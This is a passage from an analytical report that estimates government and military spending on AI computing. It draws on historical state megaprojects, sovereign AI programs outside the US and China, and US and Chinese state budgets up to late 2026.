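The researchers built working prototypes with hundreds of processors and wrote software for programming them. But the machines needed specialized programs that few customers wanted, while ordinary computers kept getting faster and cheaper. When the planned term ended in 1992, the ministry offered the software free to anyone. It then paid for a small follow-up project but didn't try again on the same scale.

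Japan's project made many Americans fear that the country would do to the US computer industry what it had done to US carmakers. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began its Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, parallel computers and AI. The three showpieces were a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

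The vehicle could follow a test road slowly but struggled with shadows and rough ground. From 1987, a new head of DARPA's computing office sharply cut spending on AI after concluding that the field wasn't ready for such ambitious goals. DARPA soon dropped the vehicle and shifted its focus to high-performance computing. By 1993 Strategic Computing no longer existed as a separate program, though some of the parallel computers and planning software it had supported were in use.

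Japan's project cost about 0.001% of GDP a year and Strategic Computing about 0.002%, so SAGE's share was at least 60 times as large as either. All three had strategic goals, so a forecaster can infer little about a project's budget from its goal alone. Fear of losing an industry to an ally led to much smaller budgets than fear of nuclear bombers did.

Strategic Computing also shows that ending an AI project doesn't necessarily reduce spending on compute. DARPA gave up on thinking machines but kept buying and developing fast computers. A forecast of compute depends more on whether total spending falls than on how the money moves between programs.

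### NEOM and the move toward data centers

Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, announced NEOM in 2017 as a $500 billion development of cities and industry on the Red Sea. Its best-known part is The Line, a planned city of nine million people between two mirrored walls 170 kilometers long. NEOM is meant to make the Saudi economy less dependent on oil, but the government also chose designs that would impress the world, and publishing them achieved much of that effect long before anyone could live there.

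The plans have since shrunk. By 2024, the government reportedly expected that by 2030 only 2.4 kilometers of The Line would be finished and fewer than 300,000 people would live there, instead of 1.5 million. An internal audit that leaked in 2025 estimated the eventual cost of the full plan at $8.8 trillion, many times Saudi Arabia's yearly GDP. The sovereign wealth fund that pays for NEOM reduced the recorded value of its largest development projects by about $8 billion and suspended work on The Line in September 2025. In January 2026, press reports described a review that would make NEOM much smaller and make data centers one of its main uses, partly because seawater could cool them.

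DataVolt, a Saudi company, agreed in 2025 to build an AI data center at NEOM, with a first phase costing $5 billion. Saudi Arabia is paying for other data centers through separate companies. It may be replacing The Line with AI as a symbol of modernity, as the theory of prestige spending would predict if foreign audiences now care more about AI than about futuristic cities. But the DataVolt deal doesn't establish that the government has moved money from The Line to AI, since DataVolt is a private developer and officials hadn't published any such transfer by early 2026.

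NEOM also shows that a project can be mostly abandoned without being formally cancelled. A ruler who has tied his reputation to a project has good reason to delay or redesign it under the same name. Forecasters who count only official cancellations would miss such cases.

### What made states stop

These cases and the earlier ones suggest five stopping rules that don't depend on profit.

| Stopping rule | Clearest example | Possible equivalent for AI |
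|---|---|---|
| Fiscal stress | NEOM, as costs grew and oil revenue disappointed | A debt crisis or a fall in export revenue |
| Loss of a rival | The Super Collider, after the Soviet collapse | A rival falls far behind or agrees to limits |
| Change of government or leadership | The cuts to AI in Strategic Computing | A new minister or agency head prefers other research |
| Goal met | Apollo | A domestic model passes a chosen test |
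| Cheaper substitute | Synthetic fuels, after oil prices fell | Cheap foreign compute or good free models |

Fiscal stress and the loss of the Soviet Union as a rival both contributed to the Super Collider's cancellation. The project might have survived either one alone, since Congress had tolerated the earlier cost increases while the Soviet Union still existed.

Changes of government had surprisingly little effect on these projects. A treaty prevented a new British government from leaving Concorde, and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation survived nearly five years under a president who disliked it. The change that mattered most to Strategic Computing was in an office director's post, which few outsiders would have been watching. It is therefore better to treat an election as raising the risk of cancellation than as a likely end date.

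After a state meets its goal, it may stop paying for construction but still have to pay to operate what it built. SAGE ran for about 20 years after completion, although its original purpose had become less important. An AI program in the same position would have to keep replacing its chips, and officials would have to defend each purchase.

Technical failure rarely stopped these projects directly. Japan let the Fifth Generation project run its full term despite weak commercial interest, and Concorde worked well as an aircraft but failed commercially. Strategic Computing comes closest to an exception, but it took a new director to act on its disappointing results.

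### How often states cancel

A rough cancellation rate is the number of projects that governments ended or sharply cut, divided by the total years, across all projects, in which they could have done so. In the table, each project's years run from when a government approved it until the government ended or sharply cut it, reached the goal or completed the planned term.

| Project | Period | Years | Ended early or sharply cut? |
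|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1945 | 4 | No |
| SAGE | 1951–1963 | 12 | No |
| Apollo | 1961–1969 | 8 | No |
| Concorde | 1962–1976 | 13 | No |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | 1980–1986 | 6 | Yes |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | 10 | No |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1987 | 4 | Yes |
| Super Collider | 1987–1993 | 7 | Yes |
| NEOM | 2017–2024 | 7 | Yes |

Four cuts in 71 project-years give a rate of 5.6% a year. The rate falls to about 2.6% if we count only the two projects that Congress abolished outright, the Super Collider and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, and include the years after the cuts to the other two. Four cuts are too few for a precise estimate. Even if these were a random sample of state projects, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 14% a year.

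These projects are far from a random sample. The Super Collider and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation are included because Congress ended them, and leaving them out lowers the rate to 3.4%. Leaving out only the two famous successes, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, raises it to 6.8%. The sample also omits projects that governments cancelled after a year or two, before they became large enough for people to remember, which is probably a bigger gap. Dull programs that legislatures renew every year are missing too, and including them would lower the rate.

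A reasonable working range for a program's yearly chance of cancellation is 3% to 10%, with around 5% as a central guess. The range extends further above 5% than below it because some early cancellations may have been forgotten. At 3%, a program has a 74% chance of surviving ten yearly reviews, and at 10% it has a 35% chance. If a government promises ten equal yearly payments and the first is certain, it will make an average of 8.8 payments at 3% and 6.5 at 10%.

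The risk probably varies from year to year. All four cuts in the table came four to seven years after approval, when costs were clearer and the original urgency had often faded. In that time, a government could build one or two generations of AI data centers. Cancellations in different countries may also happen at the same time, since a global recession or a sudden drop in the price of compute would affect many national programs at once.

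## Government AI computing programs outside the United States and China

Dozens of governments now fund sovereign AI, but most have spent little so far. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China. Its paper *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Forty percent of the countries have only one project.

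### How to read an announcement

A government usually announces a sum first, then legally commits some of it, and then spends it. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of these projects, adds up money at all three stages because its sources don't consistently separate them, so its totals are much higher than actual spending.

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", data centers with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Headlines put the cost at €30 billion. As McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported, €20 billion of this is private investment that the Commission hopes to attract. The other €10 billion is the most that the EU and its member states would pay, and only about €1 billion of that was committed, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn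 bid*:

€30 billion × 1/3 public × 1/10 committed = €1 billion

Nobody had won a contract yet, so spending on the sites themselves was still zero.

Government AI computing programs can take years to move from a budget promise to construction. Canada promised C$2 billion for AI computing in its 2024 budget, according to the *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026). In April 2026, the government opened applications to build the planned public supercomputer.

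Dividing a project's reported funding by its number of chips is a useful check on the funding figure. Mistral, a French AI developer, borrowed $830 million for a data center near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026), or about $60,000 per chip. CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, which has a little over 4,000 chips, or almost $900,000 per chip. Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map*, an unsigned tracker, gives the same $3.54 billion as the value of Stargate UAE, a far larger project. Abu Dhabi announced exactly this sum, 13 billion dirhams, for its whole digital-government strategy, so CNAS and Sovereign Fields have probably each assigned a general budget to one project.

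Performance figures can also mislead, because they depend on the precision of the arithmetic counted. The United Kingdom says its public AI computing grew from 2 to 21 exaFLOPS within a year, where one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. That figure counts less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster. At the H100 speed used earlier, 21 exaFLOPS would equal the performance of 21,000 H100 chips, but Isambard-AI, the supercomputer that provides most of it, has only about 5,400 chips of that generation.

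### The main programs

Most of the table's figures for the Gulf and the United Kingdom come from *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The figures for Japan come from Sovereign Fields and are less reliable. The GDP shares are approximate.

| Program | Public money | Power or chips | Stage in late 2026 | Stated motive | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Not published; $148 billion invested in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, including private money | 1 GW cluster on a planned 5 GW campus | Partly built | Become a global AI hub | 25% in total, public part unknown |
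| Saudi Arabia | Not published; over $100 billion planned | 2,200 MW | Mostly planned | Reduce dependence on oil | 8% in total, public part unknown |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | At least 700,000 chips at seven sites | Bidding | Independence | 0.05% in total |
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years, plus guarantees of unknown size | 500 MW | Terms of the guarantees not settled | Economic sovereignty | 0.01% a year |
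| India | ₹104 billion over five years | Over 38,000 chips | Operating and growing | Access for startups, Indian languages | 0.01% a year |
| Japan | ¥1.23 trillion in fiscal 2026, including support for chipmaking | No national total | Budgeted | Productivity and economic advantage | 0.2% a year |
| South Korea | About ₩10 trillion in 2026 for all AI programs | Up to 1,536 chips for one funded model | Model released | Become a top-three AI power | 0.4% a year |
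| France | $320 million in AI contracts, 2013–2024 | 13,800 chips and 44 MW (Mistral, privately financed) | Under construction | Strategic autonomy | 0.001% a year |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion by 2030 | 21 exaFLOPS | Operating and growing | Growth and domestic capacity | 0.01% a year |

South Korea's share matches the Apollo program's in its peak year, but the money also pays for worker training, research and help for companies adopting AI. Japan's share includes subsidies for chip factories. Neither figure shows how much each government spends on AI computing.

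Contracts are a better guide to what governments have bought. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that European governments signed AI contracts worth about $3.7 billion in the 12 years to 2024. The United Kingdom accounted for $454 million of that in 2024 alone, or about 0.01% of its GDP.

### The Gulf: wealth, tenants and American licenses

The Gulf governments can invest more than the others because they can draw on wealth as well as yearly income. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds hold more than $1.5 trillion, over twice the UAE's GDP. The $148 billion in the table comes to about 10% of GDP a year, 25 times Apollo's peak share. The comparison isn't really like for like, because a fund that buys part of an AI company or data center owns something it can sell, while NASA couldn't recover what it spent on Apollo. A fiscal ceiling based on GDP is therefore a poor guide to what the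 Gulf states might do.

Much of this money also has to earn a return, because outside partners don't usually invest for prestige. In 2024, the wealth fund Mubadala, the technology group G42 and a government council created MGX, an investment company that they expected to reach $100 billion in assets. According to ocpl's *United Arab Emirates*, MGX soon partnered with the American asset manager BlackRock.

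The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is planning data centers far larger than its roughly 11 million people need, so its five-gigawatt campus makes commercial sense only if foreigners pay to use it. G42 is building Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate, and the first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. G42 also offers "digital embassies", in which other governments can run AI systems on Emirati hardware. The UAE probably funds some projects to gain influence as well. For example, it is paying for a supercomputer in India that uses chips from the American company Cerebras (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026).

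Washington can stop this expansion by refusing export licenses, however much money or demand there is. Woodward and Rogoyski say the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get access to chips. Spending on chips is therefore limited both by what Gulf investors will pay and by what the United States will license. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that the most important technology in such data centers remains American even after delivery.

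Saudi Arabia's plan is less advanced. The government's AI company, HUMAIN, plans more than $100 billion of investment and 2,200 megawatts of data centers, or about $45 billion per gigawatt. Woodward and Rogoyski put the usual cost at almost $40 billion per gigawatt, so the budget is large enough for the target. But the one chip order that Sovereign Fields lists, 5,000 Nvidia chips for the state data agency, would use less than 1% of the planned power. After NEOM, forecasters have good reason to wait for construction before counting the rest of the planned capacity.

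The Gulf programs therefore look more like long-term commercial investment than spending without regard to returns. This reading would be tested if tenants left and the governments had to decide whether to fill the data centers at their own expense, but demand for AI computing has been too strong for that to happen.

### Europe and Canada: independence with other people's money

European officials mainly cite independence as the reason for their AI computing programs. The EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. McNeil reports that EU leaders worry that foreign suppliers could be "weaponized" against Europeans.

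The EU program depends on funding from companies that have to make a profit. EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body, describes the public role as that of an "anchor customer". Governments agree to buy computing time, which reduces the risk for private investors, who put in two euros for every euro of public money. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects the sites to start operating within 18 months, so probably in 2028.

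Even the public third was uncertain in late 2026. Eighteen member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement (Agence Europe, *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*). In November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for part of the tender so that governments could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments (EuroHPC, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

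The governments receive computing time in return for the public money, and investors could otherwise have sold that time to someone else, so the money raises spending less than a gift would. A gift covering a third of the cost would leave investors paying 67 cents for each euro of computing. In the earlier formula, this is like multiplying V by 1.5, and it would raise spending 2.25-fold if a is 0.5. The actual effect could be close to zero when customers are already waiting for capacity.

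In its 2026 budget, the Canadian government promised to help the country's AI companies get access to 500 megawatts, mainly by guaranteeing that data centers could sell their computing time. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (BetaKit, 2026) reports that Canada has 300 megawatts of AI capacity. It also reports that demand is so high that builders can choose their customers, and many prefer large foreign firms with good credit to small Canadian ones. A guarantee might therefore change who gets the computing more than how much of it exists. Economists call it crowding out when one buyer's purchases leave less of a limited supply for others.

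Guarantees also let a government announce a large project at a low expected cost. At $40 billion per gigawatt, 500 megawatts would cost about $20 billion, roughly 14 times Canada's C$2 billion commitment. If there were a 10% chance that the government had to cover half of this, the expected cost would be $1 billion. Like the rescues that Kornai described, such guarantees can encourage developers to build projects they would otherwise consider too risky.

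Canada also subsidizes its companies more directly. Nichols (2026) reports in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* that the country's C$1 billion AI Compute Access Fund now pays 80% of the cost of computing from a "sovereign" provider. A company that pays only the remaining 20% would want 25 times as much compute if a is 0.5. The only limit is the size of the fund, which at this rate can support at most C$1.25 billion of purchases.

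European electricity costs two or three times as much as American or Chinese electricity, according to McNeil, which raises the total cost of a large AI cluster by roughly 12–23%. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and draws 130–180 megawatts. A $4 billion cluster that lasts five years costs about $800 million a year. At a typical American price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 150 megawatts costs about $105 million a year, and European prices would add $105–210 million. This lowers Europe's conversion efficiency, but by much less than a long construction delay could.

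### How much AI computing governments own

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems that used AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when they opened. Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in early 2025, while the public share fell below 20%. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones.

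If the same difference in growth continued until December 2026, the ratio of private to public performance would have risen from 4 to

4 × (2.7/1.9)^1.75 ≈ 7.4

which puts the public share at about 12%. This is an extrapolation from the largest systems rather than a new count.

The true public share is probably lower. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. They consider the overall distribution broadly representative, but governments like to publicize their supercomputers and companies often keep theirs secret. In the extreme case, where the data include every public system but only 15% of all performance, the public share would have been 3% in early 2025 and would be under 2% now.

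The new government programs may not raise governments' share of AI computing much, even if they succeed. Private consortia will operate Europe's gigafactories, and private companies will own most of the data centers that Canada supports. The seven gigafactories would together have at least 700,000 chips, only about a quarter more than xAI already has at its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee.

### Could a state always build last year's model?

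In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it turned the models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used one on July 1. The episode alarmed many governments. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey published *Sovereign by necessity* that August.

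Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States could deny others access to its GPS satellites in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though the two had been allies for decades. They still conclude that almost no country can train its own frontier models at the pace of the leaders, because training costs keep rising and money alone can't buy the leading companies' know-how.

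But matching an older model gets cheaper quickly. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so "a determined state can always build last year's model". This claim is easy to check with the growth rates already given. If a frontier run costs C today and costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, last year's cost C/3.5. Since then, better algorithms have cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute. Repeating last year's run now costs

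C / (3.5 × 2.8 × 1.49) ≈ C / 15

or about $34 million if C is $500 million. Woodward and Rogoyski also give an example in which a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 costs single-digit millions in 2026. That is a slower decline, roughly tenfold in three years, and would put the cost at about $66 million. Either amount is tiny for most governments.

To stay exactly one year behind the leaders, a state would have to raise its budget 3.5-fold every year, as they do. With a fixed budget, it would fall about six months further behind each year.

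In South Korea, a consortium led by SK Telecom built a model called A.X K1 with government support. It has 519 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion for each token, and it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth as much as GPT-4 and less than 1% of a current frontier run. According to CNAS, training used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for 73 days, which would cost about $5 million at $2 per chip-hour. By the estimates above, such a model should be around two years behind the frontier.

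CNAS said in an August analysis that all sovereign models trained from scratch are far behind, which suggests that money isn't the only problem. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a national model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's models.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most countries own enough computing power to run models that others have trained. Many developers, especially in China, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To run them, a government could build a secure data center for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. It could adapt a model to its national language for under $10 million. It would also need staff to test and operate the models.

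### The case for building at the frontier

In a conflict, last year's AI model might not be good enough. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI to combat aircraft, where a few of the latest generation can beat a larger fleet of older ones. A country that can buy such aircraft but not build them will always depend on a foreign supplier.

Some evidence suggests that small gaps between models matter in cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 evaluation in which British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model, with the best closed models. In one test, the best closed models used about 20 of 41 security flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers to run their own code, while Kimi K3 used none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models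 did so in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show what those models could do at their most dangerous. A country defending itself with an open model could therefore face attackers with much better tools.

Open-weight models could also become unavailable. China could stop its companies from releasing them, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese ones. A government that waits until this happens will have to spend more to catch up.

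Europe could afford to match OpenAI's spending on compute. The company's 2026 compute budget of $50 billion is about 0.25% of the EU's GDP, well below the Apollo program's peak share of US GDP. But Europe lacks a developer with the necessary know-how, and its governments have not decided to spend that much.

Clancy and Naugle assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and work out the consequences. Their model has no numbers yet, so it can't show that the benefits justify the cost. The comparison with aircraft partly weakens their argument, because most countries that fly the latest generation of fighters bought the F-35 from the United States. This shows that allies often accept dependence even in defense.

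A European frontier AI developer would still need American-designed chips made in Taiwan. But it would give Europe some protection, because installed chips keep working for years after a supplier stops deliveries, while a foreign company can turn off its models overnight. The argument for building such a developer is quite strong for the EU, or for a group of countries that share the cost. It is much weaker for a medium-sized country acting alone, which would have to give up far more for the same protection.

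### Most governments have chosen a cheaper goal

If the EU spends its €10 billion over five years, the programs of the EU, Canada, India and the United Kingdom together cost about $3 billion a year in public money, or about 7% of what OpenAI alone plans to spend on compute in 2026. These governments are mostly buying enough domestic capacity for their researchers, companies and public services. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the British government doesn't claim in its official documents to be aiming for the frontier.

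These programs fit the earlier model of independence, in which a government pays extra to reach a minimum size and gains little from going further. The governments accept a lower return for control over their own systems, but they let private investors, who care about returns, decide how much to build. Chatham House describes even Japan's aims as economic. None of these programs is a good example of a state that will keep scaling after companies stop.

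But the minimum may rise. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to Canada's prime minister, told BetaKit that 500 megawatts would be "quite a lot right now" but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Open-weight models are also getting larger, and Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. If governments try to cover a fixed share of their countries' needs, their spending will grow with the use of AI, even if they never match the largest training runs.

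### What poorer countries can afford

By mid-2026, ten lower- and middle-income countries, including Nepal, Ghana and Cambodia, had just started their first sovereign AI projects. Nepal's GDP is about $45 billion. If Nepal spent 1% of its GDP on AI, more than twice the share of US GDP that the Apollo program took at its peak, the $450 million would not be enough for one frontier training run.

Most poorer countries can't come close to matching what richer governments spend on AI computing. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that high public debt leaves their governments little room for expensive AI programs, and that they often measure the full budgetary costs of these programs poorly. It recommends improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use existing AI. CSET, the think tank at Georgetown, also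 finds that fast adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier.

Interest is only part of what a government pays for AI chips. Suppose it borrows to buy chips that last five years and repays the loan in equal yearly installments. At 4% interest it pays 22 cents a year for each dollar of chips, and at 10% it pays 26 cents. Most of the cost comes from having to replace the chips so soon, and a low-interest loan from a development bank wouldn't change that.

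Actual projects are accordingly small. The University of Cape Town has a grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million) for a computing center that it hopes will serve around 100 users in its first year. At Mistral's cost per chip, the grant would pay for about 70 chips.

Foreign investors can help a country build more than it could by borrowing. Kenya, for example, is using its geothermal power to attract foreign partners for a data center campus. But the investors will decide when to stop expanding, based on their own returns or their government's priorities.

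## State and military AI spending in the United States and China

The United States and China have more reason than most countries to keep paying for AI after companies stop, because each fears falling behind the other. By late 2026 neither was clearly doing so. The US military had asked Congress for $46 billion for AI computing but hadn't received it. China's government was spending heavily, but US export controls limited the chips it could buy.

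### What the Pentagon asked for

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, publishes budget documents, but they contain only requests. Congress passes an authorization act that sets policy and recommends funding amounts, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, the money itself has to come from other laws.

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the department requested $1.45 trillion. About $1.1 trillion was "discretionary" funding, which Congress decides every year. The other $350 billion was "mandatory" funding, which the department hoped to get from a reconciliation bill. According to MeriTalk, such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Almost all the new AI money was in this second part, itemized in the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026):

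| Item | Request | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defenses against drones, logistics |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centers, chips, computers for use in the field |
| Loan program | $20.0 billion | Expected losses on loans to strategic industries |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| National Security Investment Fund | $1.0 billion | Investments in many industries, possibly including AI hardware |
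| AI "pace-setting projects" | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

Drone Dominance is mainly a weapons program. It includes $16.9 billion for drones, $14.4 billion for defenses against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. Only $4.5 billion, or 8%, is for the software and control systems that let drones work together. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists a further $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems, such as a refueling drone. Little of this money would go toward frontier training runs.

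The previous year's request, for fiscal 2026, had the same emphasis. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that about 90% of the $13.4 billion requested was for air, land and sea vehicles. Sherman (2025) reported in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* that finding this money meant searching hundreds of budget lines.

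The department wants to use the $46 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure to build a shared system that it would own, with regional computing centers near its military commands and a "strategic training core". It says its current practice of buying small, disconnected clusters of chips is inefficient and too expensive to continue. The training core is the closest thing in the budget to a state-owned frontier training cluster, but the department gives no price for it and doesn't say whether it would train new models or adapt existing ones.

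This program also appears in news reports under other names and amounts, so it is easy to count the same money twice. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" of secure data centers and supercomputers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports a separate procurement line that had no funding in 2025 or 2026. Both are probably part of the $46 billion.

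If the department spent the full $46 billion in one year, it would spend slightly less than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 and about 0.15% of US GDP, a little over a third of Apollo's peak share. Spread over five years, the money would be 0.03% of GDP a year. The department could choose either pace. MeriTalk reports that Republicans passed about $150 billion in defense funding by reconciliation in the previous budget cycle, to be spent over ten years, and that the department used it all in one year.

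The department's comptroller, Jules Hurst, said that mandatory funding was for one-time increases, according to the Congressional Research Service. One-time funding suits buildings better than AI chips, which need replacing within several years. If Congress paid for the first set of chips this way, the regular budget would probably have to pay for their replacements.

### What Congress has granted

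Very little of this money had been approved by late November 2026. Congressional committees left the whole $350 billion out of their bills (Washington Technology, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans*, 2026). On November 12, President Trump again urged Republicans to pass it, but it was unclear whether enough of them would (Rainey, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, 2026). A week later, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). He thought a smaller bill might still cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget.

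Republicans also had only until January 2027 to pass a reconciliation bill on their own. Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control that month, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a draft bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into regular funding. The bill includes $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for missile defense, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter, and an extra $5 billion for two groups working on drones and defenses against them. If all of these came from the mandatory request, only about $8 billion of the transfer is left for everything else, so it can replace at most a small part of the $46 billion for AI computing.

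The drone program shows that a budget request can far exceed an appropriation. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the group running the program received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and requested $54.6 billion for 2027, 242 times as much. Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The Senate draft would add $3 billion.

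The $46 billion is therefore unlikely to be spent on schedule. The episode also suggests that a security motive does not always keep AI spending high, because the United States was fighting a war and missiles and fuel competed with AI for the same money.

### The Genesis Mission, loans and shares

The Energy Department owns many of the government's most powerful supercomputers. In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that started the Genesis Mission and directed the department to combine its computers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but only Congress can appropriate money for it.

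The mission's funding was much smaller than the comparison suggests. Congress had already provided $150 million for scientific AI models in its 2025 reconciliation law, and in December 2025 the department announced about $320 million in investments for the mission. That is less than the computing cost of one current frontier training run.

The Department of Energy has relied on companies for larger systems. In October 2025 it announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The companies would invest in the project too, so the number of chips is a poor guide to public spending on it.

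The government also lends to companies and buys shares in them. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid for mostly with grants it had already awarded. That November, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's electricity.

The Pentagon's proposed loan program could lend far more than the $20 billion in the table, which covers the losses the government expects over the life of the loans. If the government expected to lose 10 cents per dollar lent, $20 billion would support $200 billion of lending, the existing legal limit. The loans could go to any industry that matters for defense, though, and the AI share is unknown.

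Even the proposed investment fund resembles a commercial actor. The department asked Congress to fund it once; after that, it would rely on investment returns and the sale of government assets. Such a fund could support an AI developer through a bad year, but it would eventually run out of money if it kept buying assets that lost value.

### The recommendation for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The commission also recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and top priority for AI supplies under defense production rules.

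In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) would call a program an “AI Manhattan Project” if the government started it, private computing resources were consolidated, and investment reached a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak.

Nothing in place by December 2026 had all three. The government started the Genesis Mission, but its budget is tiny and its purpose is scientific research. The $46 billion request is closer in size, but it would have left the companies in control of their own clusters. The commission's proposal is now mostly used as a comparison, which the Energy Department has made repeatedly. A later section covers how much compute such a project could buy.

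### What China's government spends

Estimates of Chinese state spending on AI differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things. One of the more careful early estimates is *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They started from known research budgets, estimated how much of each went to AI, and arrived at a total of $2.0–8.4 billion for 2018, including military research. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about the AI share of each budget. The estimate excludes data centers and investments in companies, where much of the later growth occurred.

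Many of those investments come from "government guidance funds", which central and local governments set up to buy stakes in private companies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, matched these funds to the companies they invested in and found that they put $184 billion into about 9,600 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The total includes all the money invested in each company, although some companies probably used AI in only part of their business. It also doesn't show how much the state lost, because a successful fund could recover its money.

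In the best-known estimate of Chinese spending on computing infrastructure, Bank of America forecast that China's AI capital expenditure in 2025 would be ¥600–700 billion, of which the government might provide up to ¥400 billion ($56 billion). At that upper limit, government spending would be about 0.3% of China's GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP, and more than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. But nobody can check the forecast against a published budget, and some of the money came from state-owned telephone companies, which have paying customers.

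China has separate state funds for chipmaking. The third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, began in 2024 with ¥344 billion (about $47.5 billion), about a third of it from six large state banks. The fund will invest the money over many years, so the yearly amount is probably several billion dollars. In January 2025 it helped set up a ¥60 billion fund for AI, so adding the two together would count some of the money twice.

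A reasonable range for all Chinese state support for AI and chips is therefore roughly $20–80 billion a year, or 0.1% to 0.4% of GDP. The high end covers Bank of America's estimate plus chip subsidies and research. The low end applies if much of the share attributed to the government came from state companies investing for profit.

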